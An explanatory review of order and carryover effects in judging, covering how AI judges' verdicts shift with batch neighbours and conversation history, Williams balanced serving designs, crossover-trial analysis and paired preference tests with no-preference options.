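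Li and Ding therefore recommend shuffling at random and fitting the full model. They also tried this on real data, comparing two methods of finding links between statistical terms. They asked the judges which links made sense. An earlier human evaluation had favoured one of the methods. With simple averaging, the results agreed with that evaluation for GPT-5.4-mini, were inconclusive for Claude and clearly favoured the other method for Gemini. With the full model, they agreed with it for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude and were inconclusive for Gemini. However, the human evaluation is not a neutral standard, because it comes from a 2020 paper that introduced the method it favoured and shares an author with Li and Ding's paper.

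### Verdicts that depend on their neighbours

Xie and Alanwar tested whether a model's verdict on an item depends on which other items are in the prompt. Five models with downloadable weights judged 2,000 items on each of three tasks: rating harmful comments, grading short student answers and giving reviews one to five stars. Each model judged every item alone and in several random batches of 25. In one example, Qwen3-4B graded a correct student answer as correct when judging it alone and in one batch, but as partly correct in two other batches.

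On harmful comments and student answers, a new random batch changed 11% to 22% of decisions. Trivial prompt edits, such as rewording the instruction, changed at most 8.4%. Four larger models changed 6% to 15% of their decisions in a new batch. On star ratings, where the five smaller models were nearly always right, a new batch changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions about whether a review deserved at least four stars.

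An accuracy test would barely reveal this. If a judge sees the same 100 items in two different batches and gets 30 wrong each time, but a different 30, then 60 verdicts change while accuracy stays the same. In the experiment, batching had little effect on how well the smaller models' verdicts separated items that people had labelled differently.

A new batch changes an item's neighbours, their order and the item's own slot. To separate these influences, Xie and Alanwar also reshuffled the same 25 items, which changes the order and the slot but not the neighbours. Let $G$ be half the probability that a decision changes. The effect of the neighbours themselves is then

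$$V_N=G_{\text{new batch}}-G_{\text{reshuffled batch}}$$

This effect accounted for at most 14% of the changed decisions, while the order of the neighbours accounted for 62% to 80%. The share for order also includes changes caused by small numerical differences between runs.

The researchers then stopped the models partway through their answers and edited what they had processed so far. Replacing only the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions on the next item, and replacing only the neighbours' texts changed 9% to 26%. Both therefore matter, although some of the changes may come from the edits mismatching texts and verdicts. Reordering the neighbours changed only 4% of decisions in the first slot, where the model has not yet given any verdicts, compared with about 10% to 12% in the other slots tested. This difference also supports the role of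 earlier verdicts.

Voting only partly removes the effect of the batch. When each of two batches was judged in nine different orders and the majority decided, 52% to 60% of the disagreements between the batches remained. A majority over 15 different batches still disagreed with the verdict on the item alone in 8% to 18% of cases. When those two verdicts disagreed, the majority matched the human label more often for four of the ten combinations of model and task, so judging an item alone is not always better.

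### Does a history of yes or no matter?

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) studied conversations instead of batches. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about computer code, forum comments and meals. They saw each item alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. With the history, the most common answer changed in 15.3% of the conditions, and the average shift was about the same after 5 turns as after 50.

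Temkit's bias score is how often the model gives a target answer with the history, minus how often it does so without it. The target is "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history and "no" after a balanced or mostly-"no" history. The average scores were +0.053 after mostly "yes", −0.101 after a balanced history and −0.113 after mostly "no". Temkit interprets the negative scores as a shift towards "no", but by this definition they mean that "no" became less common.

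| History | Change in the share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Mostly "yes" | +5 points |
| Evenly split | +10 points |
| Mostly "no" | +11 points |

The paper's examples support this reading. In one, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected a rude comment ten times out of ten when it was shown alone and approved it ten times out of ten after a mostly-"no" history, which gives a score of −1. So any history made the judges more lenient on average, and a mostly-"no" history had a larger effect than a mostly-"yes" one. That difference looks like contrast and fits the negative effects in Li and Ding's model.

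Temkit also reports that five "no"-heavy turns lowered the share of "no" by 36 to 39 points in two small models that reviewed code, wherever those turns appeared in a 50-turn conversation. But a fully balanced 50-turn history lowered it by 30 points in one model and 45 in the other, so the five skewed turns seem to have added little. When the history contained 50 factual questions instead, such as the capital of France, the shifts were only 5 and 18 points. Most of the effect therefore came from earlier judgments rather than the length of the conversation.

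In another test, three small models judged 21 items in one conversation, so each model's earlier answers were part of its context. In one run, the clearly good items came first, then the borderline ones, then the clearly bad ones. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fourteenth item. The rise cannot be attributed to carryover alone, because a judge with no memory would also reject more items as they got worse. Temkit acknowledges this in an appendix.

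The other run, which mixed good and bad items, showed no clear trend over the conversation, although 21 positions are too few to rule out a moderate one. Its verdicts still differed from those given when the same items were judged alone, with an average bias score of −0.116, compared with −0.015 in the sorted run. Temkit again describes this as a shift towards "no", which is doubtful for the same reason as before. Because both runs used the same items, the difference between their averages is better evidence of carryover than the rise within the sorted run. Mixing the items also did not bring the average closer to that of fresh calls.

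### Separate the items or correct the results

Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for each important judgment, and Xie and Alanwar recommend one item per prompt when items are ambiguous. Separate calls need not cost much more than batches, because many providers charge less for instructions they have recently processed and stored. Suppose the instructions take 1,000 tokens, the units of text that models process, and each item takes 200. If stored text costs a tenth of the normal price, a separate call costs as much as 300 ordinary input tokens, compared with 1,200 without the discount. In a batch of 25 without stored instructions, each item costs 240. These figures leave out the output and the initial cost of storing the instructions, and some providers store only longer texts.

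Li and Ding's approach keeps the batch and corrects for carryover afterwards. This suits a ranking, which combines many verdicts on each item. It is less useful for training data with only one or two verdicts on each pair, because the correction estimates an item's quality from repeated judgments and cannot identify which individual verdicts were wrong.

Researchers can shorten sessions and add breaks, but human labellers will still remember some earlier items. Researchers therefore also have to order the items so that carryover does not favour one option.

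## How do balanced serving orders cancel position and carryover effects?

A balanced set of orders puts every item in every position equally often. Any fixed advantage of a position then helps all items equally and disappears when researchers compare their average scores. Some designs also make every item follow every other item equally often, which spreads carryover almost evenly. A little carryover bias remains because no item follows itself.

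### Two items in two orders

In the simplest balanced design, half the assessors taste item A and then item B, and the other half taste B and then A. Medical researchers use the same plan in crossover trials, in which each patient receives several treatments in turn. According to *A scientific review on advances in statistical methods for crossover design* (2024), this AB/BA design is the most common crossover design in the literature.

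Suppose A deserves a score of 7 and B a score of 6, and any sample loses 0.4 points when it comes second.

| Order | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 7.0 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| B first | 6.6 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 6.8 | 5.8 | 1.0 |

One order overstates A's lead by 0.4 and the other understates it by 0.4, so the average is right.

Now suppose there is also carryover, with A lowering the next sample's score by 0.6 and B lowering it by 0.2. B's score after A drops to 5.0, and A's score after B drops to 6.4. A's lead becomes 2.0 in one order and 0.4 in the other, which averages 1.2. The position effect still cancels, but half the difference between the two carryover effects remains in the average. If both items had lowered the next score by the same amount, the average would have been correct. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, derive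 the same condition for political science experiments. Combining the two orders gives the correct average effect only if the average carryover is equal in both.

### From rotation to a Williams design

Four items can be served in 24 different orders, but a Latin square balances their positions with only four of those orders. A Latin square is a grid in which each row is a serving order, each column is a position, and each item appears once in every row and once in every column. The easiest way to build one is by rotation, moving the first item to the end for each new row: 1234, 2341, 3412, 4123.

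Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* points out that such a square does not balance which item follows which. Item 2 comes directly after item 1 in three of the four orders, while items 3 and 4 never follow it directly.

Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to balance both position and carryover effects. For an even number of items $n$, the first order starts with 1 and then alternates between low and high numbers: 1, 2, $n$, 3, $n-1$ and so on. Each later order adds 1 to every number in the previous one, except that $n$ becomes 1. With four items, this gives the following square.

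| Order | Neighbours |
|---|---|
| 1 2 4 3 | 1→2, 2→4, 4→3 |
| 2 3 1 4 | 2→3, 3→1, 1→4 |
| 3 4 2 1 | 3→4, 4→2, 2→1 |
| 4 1 3 2 | 4→1, 1→3, 3→2 |

Four items form 12 ordered pairs, and each pair appears once in the right-hand column. Each item also appears once in each position.

The rule works because the first order contains every possible step between neighbours once. A step is the distance counted upwards from one item to the next, returning to 1 after 4, so the steps in 1243 are 1, 2 and 3. Adding 1 to every number keeps the steps the same but changes the items where they start. Over the four orders, each step therefore starts once from each item, so every ordered pair occurs once. The same holds for six items. The documentation of the statistics program SAS gives the first order as 1 2 6 3 5 4, with steps of 1, 4, 3, 2 and 5.

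The rule fails when the number of items is odd. With five items, the steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 10, which is two trips around the circle of five. An order that used each step once would therefore end on the item it started with, but each item can appear only once. The same happens for every odd number $n$, because the steps add up to $n(n-1)/2$, which is a multiple of $n$ when $n$ is odd.

Williams therefore used two squares for an odd number of items, which takes $2n$ orders instead of $n$. With five items, one square can start from 12534, whose steps are 1, 3, 3 and 1, and the other from its reverse, 43521, whose steps are 4, 2, 2 and 4. Together, the two starting orders contain every step twice, so the ten orders contain every ordered pair twice.

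In *Designs to Balance the Effect of Order of Presentation*, MacFie, Bratchell and colleagues (1989) introduced these designs to consumer tests and published ready-made tables for 4 to 16 samples and about 50 consumers.

A Williams design balances only direct neighbours. In the four-item square above, item 3 never comes two places after item 1. Williams also described designs that balance the effects of all earlier items. These work when $n$ is a prime or a power of a prime, and they need $n(n-1)$ orders, which is 12 for four items and 20 for five. Researchers usually assume that only the previous item matters, but this is risky with some AI judges. Li and Ding found that Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts depended on the three verdicts before them.

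### What cancels and what remains

Statisticians describe a tasting session with a crossover model. In a version close to the one that Kunert and Sailer (2004), in *On Nearly Balanced Designs for Sensory Trials*, use, the score that assessor $j$ gives in position $i$ is

$$y_{ij}=a_j+p_i+t_{d(i,j)}+c_{d(i-1,j)}+e_{ij}$$

Here $d(i,j)$ is the item that assessor $j$ receives in position $i$, $a_j$ is the assessor's generosity, and $p_i$ is the effect of the position. The item's own effect is $t$, the carryover from the previous item is $c$, and $e_{ij}$ is random error. The first item has no carryover.

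When a researcher averages each item's scores over a complete Williams design, differences in assessors' generosity cancel because every assessor scores every item. Position effects cancel because every item occupies every position equally often. Random error remains but shrinks as the number of assessors grows.

Carryover cancels only in part. Each item receives carryover from every other item but never from itself. The difference between the averages of items $v$ and $w$ is therefore

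$$\bar y_v-\bar y_w=t_v-t_w-\frac{c_v-c_w}{n}+\text{error}$$

An item that spoils the taste of the next one gains a small advantage, because every competitor sometimes follows it but it never follows itself. Suppose item 1 lowers the next item's score by one point and the other three items have no carryover. The table shows how this changes each item's average.

| Item | Rotation | Williams design |
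|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 |

Under rotation, carryover lowers only item 2's score, making it look 0.75 points worse than items 3 and 4. Under the Williams design, carryover lowers the scores of items 2, 3 and 4 equally, so comparisons between them are fair. Item 1 still looks 0.25 points better than it should.

The rotation does no worse on average than a design that balances neighbours if the researcher randomly assigns the numbers to the products. Each of the other products then has a one-in-three chance of being served right after the harmful one and losing 0.75 points, an average loss of 0.25. Kunert and Sailer prove that, for a broad class of position-balanced designs, the average bias under random numbering does not depend on which item follows which. Balancing the neighbours prevents an unlucky numbering from harming one product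 much more than the others.

The remaining bias is often tiny. In the test of three grape juices, it would have shifted the 3.7-point gap in overall liking between the good and poor juices by about 0.04 points.

Researchers can remove the remaining carryover effect by letting each item follow itself as often as it follows each of the others. Penn State calls such designs strongly balanced and builds one by repeating the last item of each order in a balanced square: ABCDD, BDACC, CADBB, DCBAA. Each item then follows every item, including itself, once, so the carryover cancels. But the assessor who gets the first order scores D twice, and an unusually generous assessor would raise D's average more than the other items' averages, so the researcher has to estimate each assessor's generosity and subtract it. With two items, the orders ABBA, BAAB, AABB and BBAA avoid this problem, but each assessor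 has to taste four samples.

### Lists in AI judging

AI researchers often rotate lists without balancing which item follows which. Shi and colleagues, for example, asked AI judges to pick the best of three answers, shown in the orders 123, 231 and 312. Each answer appears once in each position, but answer 2 directly follows answer 1 twice, while answer 1 never directly follows answer 2.

Carryover could change the winner even when the orders 123, 231 and 312 put each answer in every position once. Suppose answer 1 is poor, answers 2 and 3 are equally good, and the judge overrates whichever answer comes straight after the poor one. It picks answer 2 in the orders 123 and 312. In 231 nothing follows the poor answer, so the judge picks between answers 2 and 3 at random. Answer 2 therefore wins 83% of the verdicts on average. Half the time it wins in all three orders, which makes the judge appear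 perfectly consistent.

Adding the mirror-image orders 132, 213 and 321 corrects the carryover imbalance. Answer 3 now benefits from carryover as often as answer 2, and each wins half of the six verdicts. This doubles the number of calls to the judge and uses every possible order of three items.

For longer lists, neighbours can sometimes be balanced without adding orders. Xu and colleagues varied the order of a five-option rubric with five forward rotations and five backward ones. Options 1 and 2 are neighbours in eight of the ten orders, but options 1 and 3 never are. Ten orders from a Williams design would balance the positions just as well, and each option would directly follow every other option twice. However, a Williams order scrambles the scale, while a rotation such as 34512 keeps most of it in its natural sequence, and nobody has tested whether scrambling makes a rubric harder for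 an AI judge to use.

Rotation is enough if position is the only problem. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure a model's beliefs from the probabilities it gives to multiple-choice answers. The answers are rotated so that each appears once in every position, and the results are combined. With five answers, this takes five calls instead of the 120 needed to try every order. Rotation removes position bias exactly if each position adds a fixed amount to the score of whichever answer is there.

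*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) describes a full Williams design with language models. The models worked with ten therapeutic frameworks on 15 clinical cases, and a ten-item Williams square set the order of the frameworks. Each of the square's ten orders ran three times per case, for 450 runs per model. Every model saw the same orders, so chance differences in order could not explain differences between the models.

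The benefit of a Williams design over ordinary shuffling can be small. Li and Ding prove that, when a judge goes through a list and accepts or rejects each item, both methods give an item the same expected acceptance rate. As in Kunert and Sailer's result, the Williams design only reduces the variation around that rate. How much it helps depends on how unevenly the judge treats the positions. With six equally good items, their model of Claude Haiku 4.5 accepts the first item 91% of the time, the second 42%, and the others between 51% and 54%. Their model of Gemini 2.5 Flash has almost no position effect to balance, since it accepts items in every position between 66% and 70% of the time.

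Li and Ding's gain of 1 to 3 percentage points with Claude's coefficients came from simulated lists of only six items. They expect smaller gains for longer lists, because most of the unevenness is in the first position, which is a smaller share of a longer list. The design also made little difference once they fitted their full statistical model, which already corrects for position and earlier verdicts.

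### Does a systematic design justify the usual analysis?

Before 1989, the standard advice in sensory science was to serve the products in random order. Kunert and Sailer worried that MacFie's tables would lead researchers to abandon randomisation. The usual statistical test assumes that the errors in the scores are independent and equally variable, which may not hold if, for instance, some assessors tire faster than others. A fixed table of orders lacks the protection that random assignment gives the test against such problems.

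Shuffling each assessor's order would restore this protection but destroy the neighbour balance. Kunert and Sailer recommend a method by R. A. Bailey that preserves the balance. The researcher keeps the table of orders and randomly assigns products to its numbers and assessors to its rows. Kunert and Sailer prove that this justifies the usual test for an important class of balanced designs, provided there is no carryover. Li and Ding also randomised the numbering, drawing a new assignment for each Williams square.

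If there is carryover, the usual test is no longer exact, but with a balanced design it tends to miss real differences rather than report false ones. Kunert and Sailer simulated ten assessors who each rated five products from 0 to 10. When one product was a full point worse than another, the test detected the difference 62% of the time. When they gave a third product an extreme carryover effect of ten points, the whole length of the scale, the estimated difference between the first two products stayed correct, but the test never detected it. The analysis counted the carryover as random error, which made the scores appear about 16 times more variable than they were.

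Removing one of the ten assessors upset the balance slightly, but the test remained conservative. It did worse with a badly unbalanced design in which 15 assessors each tasted three of the five products, and one product followed another four times but never preceded it. With the same extreme carryover, the test found a difference between two identical products 8.9% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

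Small departures from balance matter because consumers do not always turn up. With five products, a Williams design is complete only when the number of consumers is a multiple of ten. Hasted, Buck and Wakeling (2001), in *Cyclic presentation order designs for consumer research*, show that Williams designs belong to a larger family, in which each square is built from its first row by the same adding-one rule. For odd numbers of products, they searched this family for pairs and triples of squares that are balanced together. With five products, a pair suits 10 consumers and a triple suits 15, so researchers can combine them to balance tests with 10, 15, 20, 25 and so on. An absence or two then leaves the test closer to a complete design.

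### Why testing for carryover can mislead

Researchers running an AB/BA test cannot check for carryover and deal with it only if it appears, because the same scores can have another explanation. Suppose A scores 7.0 when it comes first and 6.6 when it comes second, while B scores 6.0 in both positions. B may lower the next item's score by 0.4. Or A may score lower in second place whatever came before it, while B does not. Statisticians call the second explanation an interaction of item and position.

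Carryover and an interaction with position predict the same four averages. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* describes a model in which the two are mathematically the same. Its carryover term multiplies an indicator for the second period by an indicator for not being on the active drug, and an interaction term would be identical. The choice matters because carryover would make A's true lead 1.0, while an interaction would make the lead depend on position and average 0.8. A group that tastes A twice could distinguish the two explanations. The second A should score 7.0 if B causes the drop and 6.6 if position does.

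In 1965, the statistician James Grizzle proposed a two-stage procedure for AB/BA trials, which became standard advice in medical textbooks. The researcher first adds up each person's two scores and compares the two groups' totals. If the totals differ by more than chance would explain, the researcher assumes there was carryover and compares A and B using only the first scores. Otherwise, the researcher uses all the scores.

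The procedure is unsafe because its two stages are not independent. By chance, more generous people may land in the group that tastes A first. Their totals are then higher, so the test result indicates carryover. The researcher then uses only the scores from the first tasting, which compares A's ratings from the generous group with B's ratings from the stricter one. The same chance imbalance that produced the carryover result now makes A look better.

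Suppose A and B are identical, there is no carryover, and each person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5. The researcher tests for carryover at a 10% threshold and compares A and B at a 5% threshold. In large groups, 10% of experiments will falsely show carryover, and about 37% of those will also falsely show a difference between A and B. This raises the overall rate of false differences from 5% to about 8%.

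The procedure also often misses real carryover. Totals vary a lot because some people score more generously than others, and Liu and Zhang show that, under mild conditions, the carryover test is less able to detect an effect than the main comparison. Failing to detect carryover is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

Peter Freeman exposed the flaws of the two-stage procedure in 1989, but more than 30 years later the medical statistician Stephen Senn was still finding it in use. In *Do not resurrect the two-stage procedure* (2022), Senn uses a simple simulation to show why researchers should abandon it. In *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, he compares the procedure to medical screening. Before screening for a disease, a doctor must show how often the test misses cases, how often it gives false positives and how common the disease is. Researchers who screen for carryover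 should have to do the same.

### Preventing carryover or adjusting for it

A researcher can also skip the test and always include carryover in the model. Williams designed his squares for this purpose, but Kunert and Sailer note that many researchers use them only as a precaution and compare the unadjusted averages.

Adjusting costs some precision, because the same scores now have to estimate the carryover effects as well. Under the crossover model above, the share of the information about item differences that survives the adjustment in a Williams design is

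$$1-\frac{1}{n^2-n-1}$$

This is 80% for three items, 91% for four and 97% for six. It is zero for two items, which means an AB/BA test cannot correct for carryover by comparing each person's own scores.

With four or more items, the loss is small if the model is right, but Senn argues that it usually isn't. The model assumes that an item changes the next score by a fixed amount, whatever the next item is. In *Is the ‘simple carry‐over’ model useful?*, Senn (1992) considers a trial that uses a Williams square to test several doses of a drug whose effect does not rise in proportion to the dose. If the response levels off at high doses, for example, leftover drug adds a lot to the effect of a weak dose and little to that of a strong one. Senn shows that neither the balanced design nor the usual adjustment guarantees protection against carryover in such a trial.

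A more flexible model can give each ordered pair its own carryover effect, which Penn State's *Higher-order Carryover Effects* calls complex carryover. With two items, the model has four carryover effects instead of two. With six items, it has 36 instead of six, and estimating them takes far more data.

Senn therefore prefers to prevent carryover with a long enough washout, a pause that lets the previous treatment wear off. This seems to work in some fields. *Carry-over in cross-over trials in bioequivalence* examines two large series of trials that compared versions of the same drug, and reports that carryover was absent or rare. The paper also argues that testing for carryover first causes bias in larger designs, as it does in AB/BA trials. Kunert and Sailer, who support balanced designs, agree that prevention comes first. They worry that researchers who trust the design will put less effort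 into washout.

In a taste test, a washout uses water, crackers and time to reduce carryover between samples. For an AI judge, nothing carries over between separate calls, but items in the same prompt can still affect one another. For lists, developers can instead change the model so that order cannot matter. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) describes a film and book recommendation system that controls which parts of the prompt the model can draw on and treats all the candidates as if they were in the same position. With two small language models, the system produced almost the same ranking whatever the input order, and its recommendations remained competitive in quality. This method requires access to the model's internals, so most users of commercial AI judges cannot use it.

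### What balance cannot do

Balancing the order corrects the average result but not the individual verdicts. In a balanced design, a judge that always picks the first answer gives each answer 50% of the wins, but its verdicts still don't show which answer is better. The same limit applies to AI systems that rank lists. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) reports that methods that treat input positions equally on average can still produce rankings that change with the input order.

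Balanced orders also fail to cancel position bias when the bias differs between items. Suppose two answers are equally good when people read them alone, but one is long and the other short. Coming first adds 0.2 points to the short answer and 0.6 to the long one, because readers skim a long answer if it comes second. Averaged over both orders, the short answer gains 0.1 points and the long one gains 0.3. The long answer therefore wins by 0.2 points even though the test is balanced, and adding more judges makes this wrong result look more certain.

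## How does a paired preference test handle ties and imaginary preferences?

In a paired preference test, each person tries two samples and says which they prefer. Depending on the test's rules, people who like both equally must either guess or tick a "no preference" box. Neither rule gives a reliable count of these people, because many people state a preference even when both samples are the same product. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003) found in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* that only about 30% of people ticked "no preference" when they compared identical potato chips.

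### The standard procedure

The US standards body ASTM describes how to run these tests in its *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2012). The researcher recruits people who buy the product or might buy it, not trained tasters. Staff prepare the samples out of sight, in identical cups with random three-digit codes. Half the people get A first and half get B first. Everyone tastes in the same direction, such as left to right, and can usually taste again. ASTM advises against asking anything except which sample they prefer, because that answer could influence their answers to later questions.

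The international standard ISO 5495 describes a similar procedure but uses it to test whether people perceive a difference in the strength of an attribute, such as saltiness (ISO, 2005). CEN's *Sensory analysis* (2007), the European edition, notes that researchers can also use paired tests for preference, but its rules do not cover questions about liking.

Suppose 100 people take a preference test and 60 choose A. If nobody really preferred either sample, each choice would be like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be

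$$p=2\sum_{k=60}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{100}\approx 0.057$$

Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05, so 60–40 narrowly fails, while 61–39 passes with 0.035. These values come from a two-sided test, which detects a preference in either direction. A one-sided test detects only a preference for A, which halves the p-value for 60–40 to 0.028. The researcher must choose the direction before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards would double the rate of false positives.

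The 60–40 result is compatible with anywhere from about 50% to 70% of all customers preferring A, so a non-significant result does not show that people like the products equally. Even if 60% of all customers preferred A, a two-sided test of 100 people would detect this less than half the time. ASTM's tables show how many people a one-sided test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a preference, with a 5% risk of a false positive.

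| True split | People needed |
|---|---|
| 70–30 | 38 |
| 65–35 | 70 |
| 60–40 | 158 |
| 55–45 | 620 |

A company that wants to show that a cheaper recipe is not much worse needs a different test, called a non-inferiority test. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2024) describes how it works. The researcher decides in advance how much loss is acceptable, such as a 45–55 split against the new recipe, then checks whether the results rule out anything worse.

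### Can people tell the samples apart?

A 50–50 result could mean that people cannot tell the products apart, or that half clearly prefer one and half the other. The preference test cannot distinguish these cases, so sensory scientists often start with a discrimination test, in which people try to detect a difference and their answers are either right or wrong. If people cannot detect a change in the recipe, there is little point in asking which version they prefer.

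*Fast likelihood evaluation for multivariate sensory discrimination models* (Greengard, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes two common discrimination tests. In the triangle test, people get three samples, two of them the same, and pick the odd one out. In the duo-trio test, they try a reference sample and then say which of two others matches it. In a third, the tetrad test, people sort four samples, two of each product, into matching pairs.

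The percentage of right answers depends on the test as well as on how different the products are. Thurstone's model provides a common scale, d-prime, which is the distance between the two products' average sensations divided by the standard deviation of a single sensation:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sigma}$$

The table shows the model's predicted results for two products that differ in one attribute, with a d-prime of 1. It includes the simple paired comparison from ISO 5495.

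| Test | Task | Right by guessing | Right when d-prime is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison | Pick the sweeter of two | 50% | 76% |
| Duo-trio | Pick the one that matches the reference | 50% | 58% |
| Tetrad | Sort four into two matching pairs | 33% | 49% |
| Triangle | Pick the odd one out of three | 33% | 42% |

Someone who scores 76% in the paired comparison and 42% in the triangle test is equally sensitive in both. The triangle test is harder because it requires judging which two sensations are closest, and random variation can easily make the two identical samples feel further apart than two different ones. In the paired comparison, the person knows what to look for and only has to decide which sample has more of it.

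People who cannot tell the products apart also distort the preference test. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985) points out that their choices are due to chance. If 40% of people cannot tell the difference and the rest prefer A by 70–30, the expected result is 62–38, which understates how strongly the people who notice the difference prefer A. The paper compares two ways of measuring both preference and the ability to tell the products apart in one session: four paired comparisons, or two triangle tests followed by a single preference question.

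AI benchmarks with objectively correct labels, such as JudgeBench, work somewhat like discrimination tests. If a judge does little better than chance on them, its preferences between similar answers are weak evidence of which answer is better.

### Preferences between identical samples

Jeon and colleagues gave more than 2,000 consumers pairs of samples that were identical, as far as the researchers could ensure. When the answer sheet had one "no preference" option, about 30% chose it, whether it was listed first, second or third. Up to 60% chose a "no preference" option when there were two or three of them. Korean consumers chose "no preference" less often than Americans did. Earlier work had reported that 40% preferred one sample, 40% preferred the other and 20% preferred neither, but Jeon and colleagues did not always find this split.

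In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (2008), Kim, Lee and colleagues tested potato chips, orange juice and chocolate chip cookies. A majority of people again reported preferences between identical samples. Asking them to rate how much they liked each sample, instead of which they preferred, produced slightly fewer false preferences. A six-point scale produced the fewest, but Kim and colleagues attribute this to its small number of categories. Two ratings are more likely to match when there are fewer to choose from.

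People may report these preferences because being asked to compare two samples suggests that they differ. Some may also notice real variation, since two chips from the same bag are never exactly alike. Either way, researchers can use identical pairs to measure how often people state a preference when the products don't meaningfully differ.

Researchers can also use identical pairs to isolate the effect of a label. *Half-Blind Tasting* (2020) describes an experiment in which people taste the same wine from two bottles side by side. One bottle shows its label and supermarket price, and the other is covered in brown paper. One person's choice is weak evidence, because many people would state a preference between identical wines anyway. But if the group favours or avoids the visible bottle, the label or the price is probably responsible. Researchers still have to balance the bottles' positions.

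Developers could test AI judges in a similar way, by putting the same answer in both slots and repeating the comparison many times. Any consistent lean would have to come from the position or its letter. This could check the strong lean towards the second summary that *BayesJudge* estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding a model's name to one copy would measure the effect of the name. However, a language model can easily recognise exact copies. It might call them a tie but still favour one position when two equally good answers are worded differently, so developers should test both kinds of pair.

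### Using identical pairs as a baseline

If 70% of people state a preference between identical chips, a researcher should also expect 70% to state a preference between two different products that people like equally. Ennis and Ennis proposed measuring this expected share for each type of product and called it an identicality norm, according to *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014).

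Comparing results with the norm can reveal preferences that comparing them with 50–50 would miss. Suppose people who try identical samples choose the first 42% of the time, the second 28% and neither 30%. In a balanced test of two equally liked products, these shares average out to 35% for A, 35% for B and 30% for neither.

| | Prefer A | No preference | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody has a real preference | 35 | 30 | 35 |
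| Observed | 45 | 10 | 45 |

A and B are tied, so the ordinary test detects no overall preference. But only 10 of the 100 people chose "no preference", far fewer than the expected 30. If the norm is accurate, a count this far from 30 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. The market probably has two groups with opposite tastes, in which case replacing A with B would displease the group that prefers A.

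The norm is itself an estimate, but the test proposed by Ennis and Ennis treats it as exact. Christensen and colleagues show that the test therefore gives too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample. If researchers estimate all three shares from 100 people and then test another 100, the false-positive rate is about 22% instead of the intended 5%. Basing the norm on 1,000 people reduces the rate to about 7%. Christensen and colleagues compared five tests and found two that keep the false-positive rate under control with ordinary sample sizes and still detect real differences well.

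The norm also has to come from the same kind of test. Jeon's results show that the share of "no preference" answers depends on how many such options the test offers and on who is answering, so a norm for American chip eaters given one option would not suit Korean consumers given two.

Researchers can also give each person both an identical pair and the pair of interest. Alfaro-Rodriguez, Angulo and O'Mahony (2007), in *Be your own placebo*, proposed a double test to establish the expected shares. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, also describe using the identical pair to screen out answers from people who avoid the "no preference" option.

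*Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* reports that this screening often leaves only 20% to 35% of the original sample, as one would expect if about 30% choose "no preference" on an identical pair. With unusual instructions and questions designed to reverse the pressure to state a preference, 80% to 90% remained. The people who pass may also differ from other customers, since some may tick "no preference" readily even when they have a slight preference.

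### Should people be allowed to have no preference?

ASTM permits both forced choice and a "no preference" option. In a forced choice, people with no preference pick a sample at random and can say so in the comments. If the option is offered, the researcher must always report how many people chose it. Compusense's *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (2015) notes that researchers increasingly offer it, for example when testing advertising claims.

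A "no preference" option makes the answers harder to analyze. The trade magazine Quirk's describes three methods for handling a result such as 48 people preferring A, 32 preferring B and 20 having no preference.

| Treatment of the 20 people | Result | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 48–32 | 0.09 |
| Split them evenly | 58–42 | 0.13 |
| Split them in proportion to the other votes | 60–40 | 0.057 |

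Splitting the no-preference votes in proportion overstates the evidence, because it adds 12 votes for A and 8 for B that nobody cast. The article recommends a test that keeps all three answers (A, B and no preference) separate, and says that in practice this is almost the same as leaving out undecided people.

Critics argue that a no-preference option makes the test less able to detect a preference, because fewer people choose a side. This depends on why people tick it. If the 20 undecided people would only have guessed, a forced choice would give 58–42 on average, which is weaker evidence than 48–32 without them. But some people may tick the box to avoid a difficult decision, even though they lean slightly towards one product. If a forced choice would have split these 20 people 14–6, the result would be 62–38, with a p-value of 0.02, and the option would have hidden a preference that the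 forced choice could detect.

Most people state a preference even between identical samples, so the votes for A and B will include some from people who prefer neither. A "no preference" option therefore records some ties but does not count them accurately.

### What a forced choice hides

A forced choice doesn't record ties at all, and *BayesJudge* includes a proof that its results cannot show how many there were. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the shares of people who prefer each option and $\pi_T$ the share with no preference. If people with no preference pick A with probability $a$, the share of votes for A is

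$$q=\pi_A+a\,\pi_T$$

The researcher sees only $q$, and many combinations of preferences and ties give the same value. For example, if undecided people split evenly, all three groups in the table would vote 60–40.

| Prefer A | No preference | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 20% | 80% | 0% |

Recruiting more people would make the 60% more precise but would not show which row is right. The forced choice does reveal A's overall lead, which is 20 points in every row, but only if the undecided people split evenly. This is why balancing the order matters. If A always came first and 60% of undecided people picked the first option, the result would be 60–40 even if nobody had a preference.

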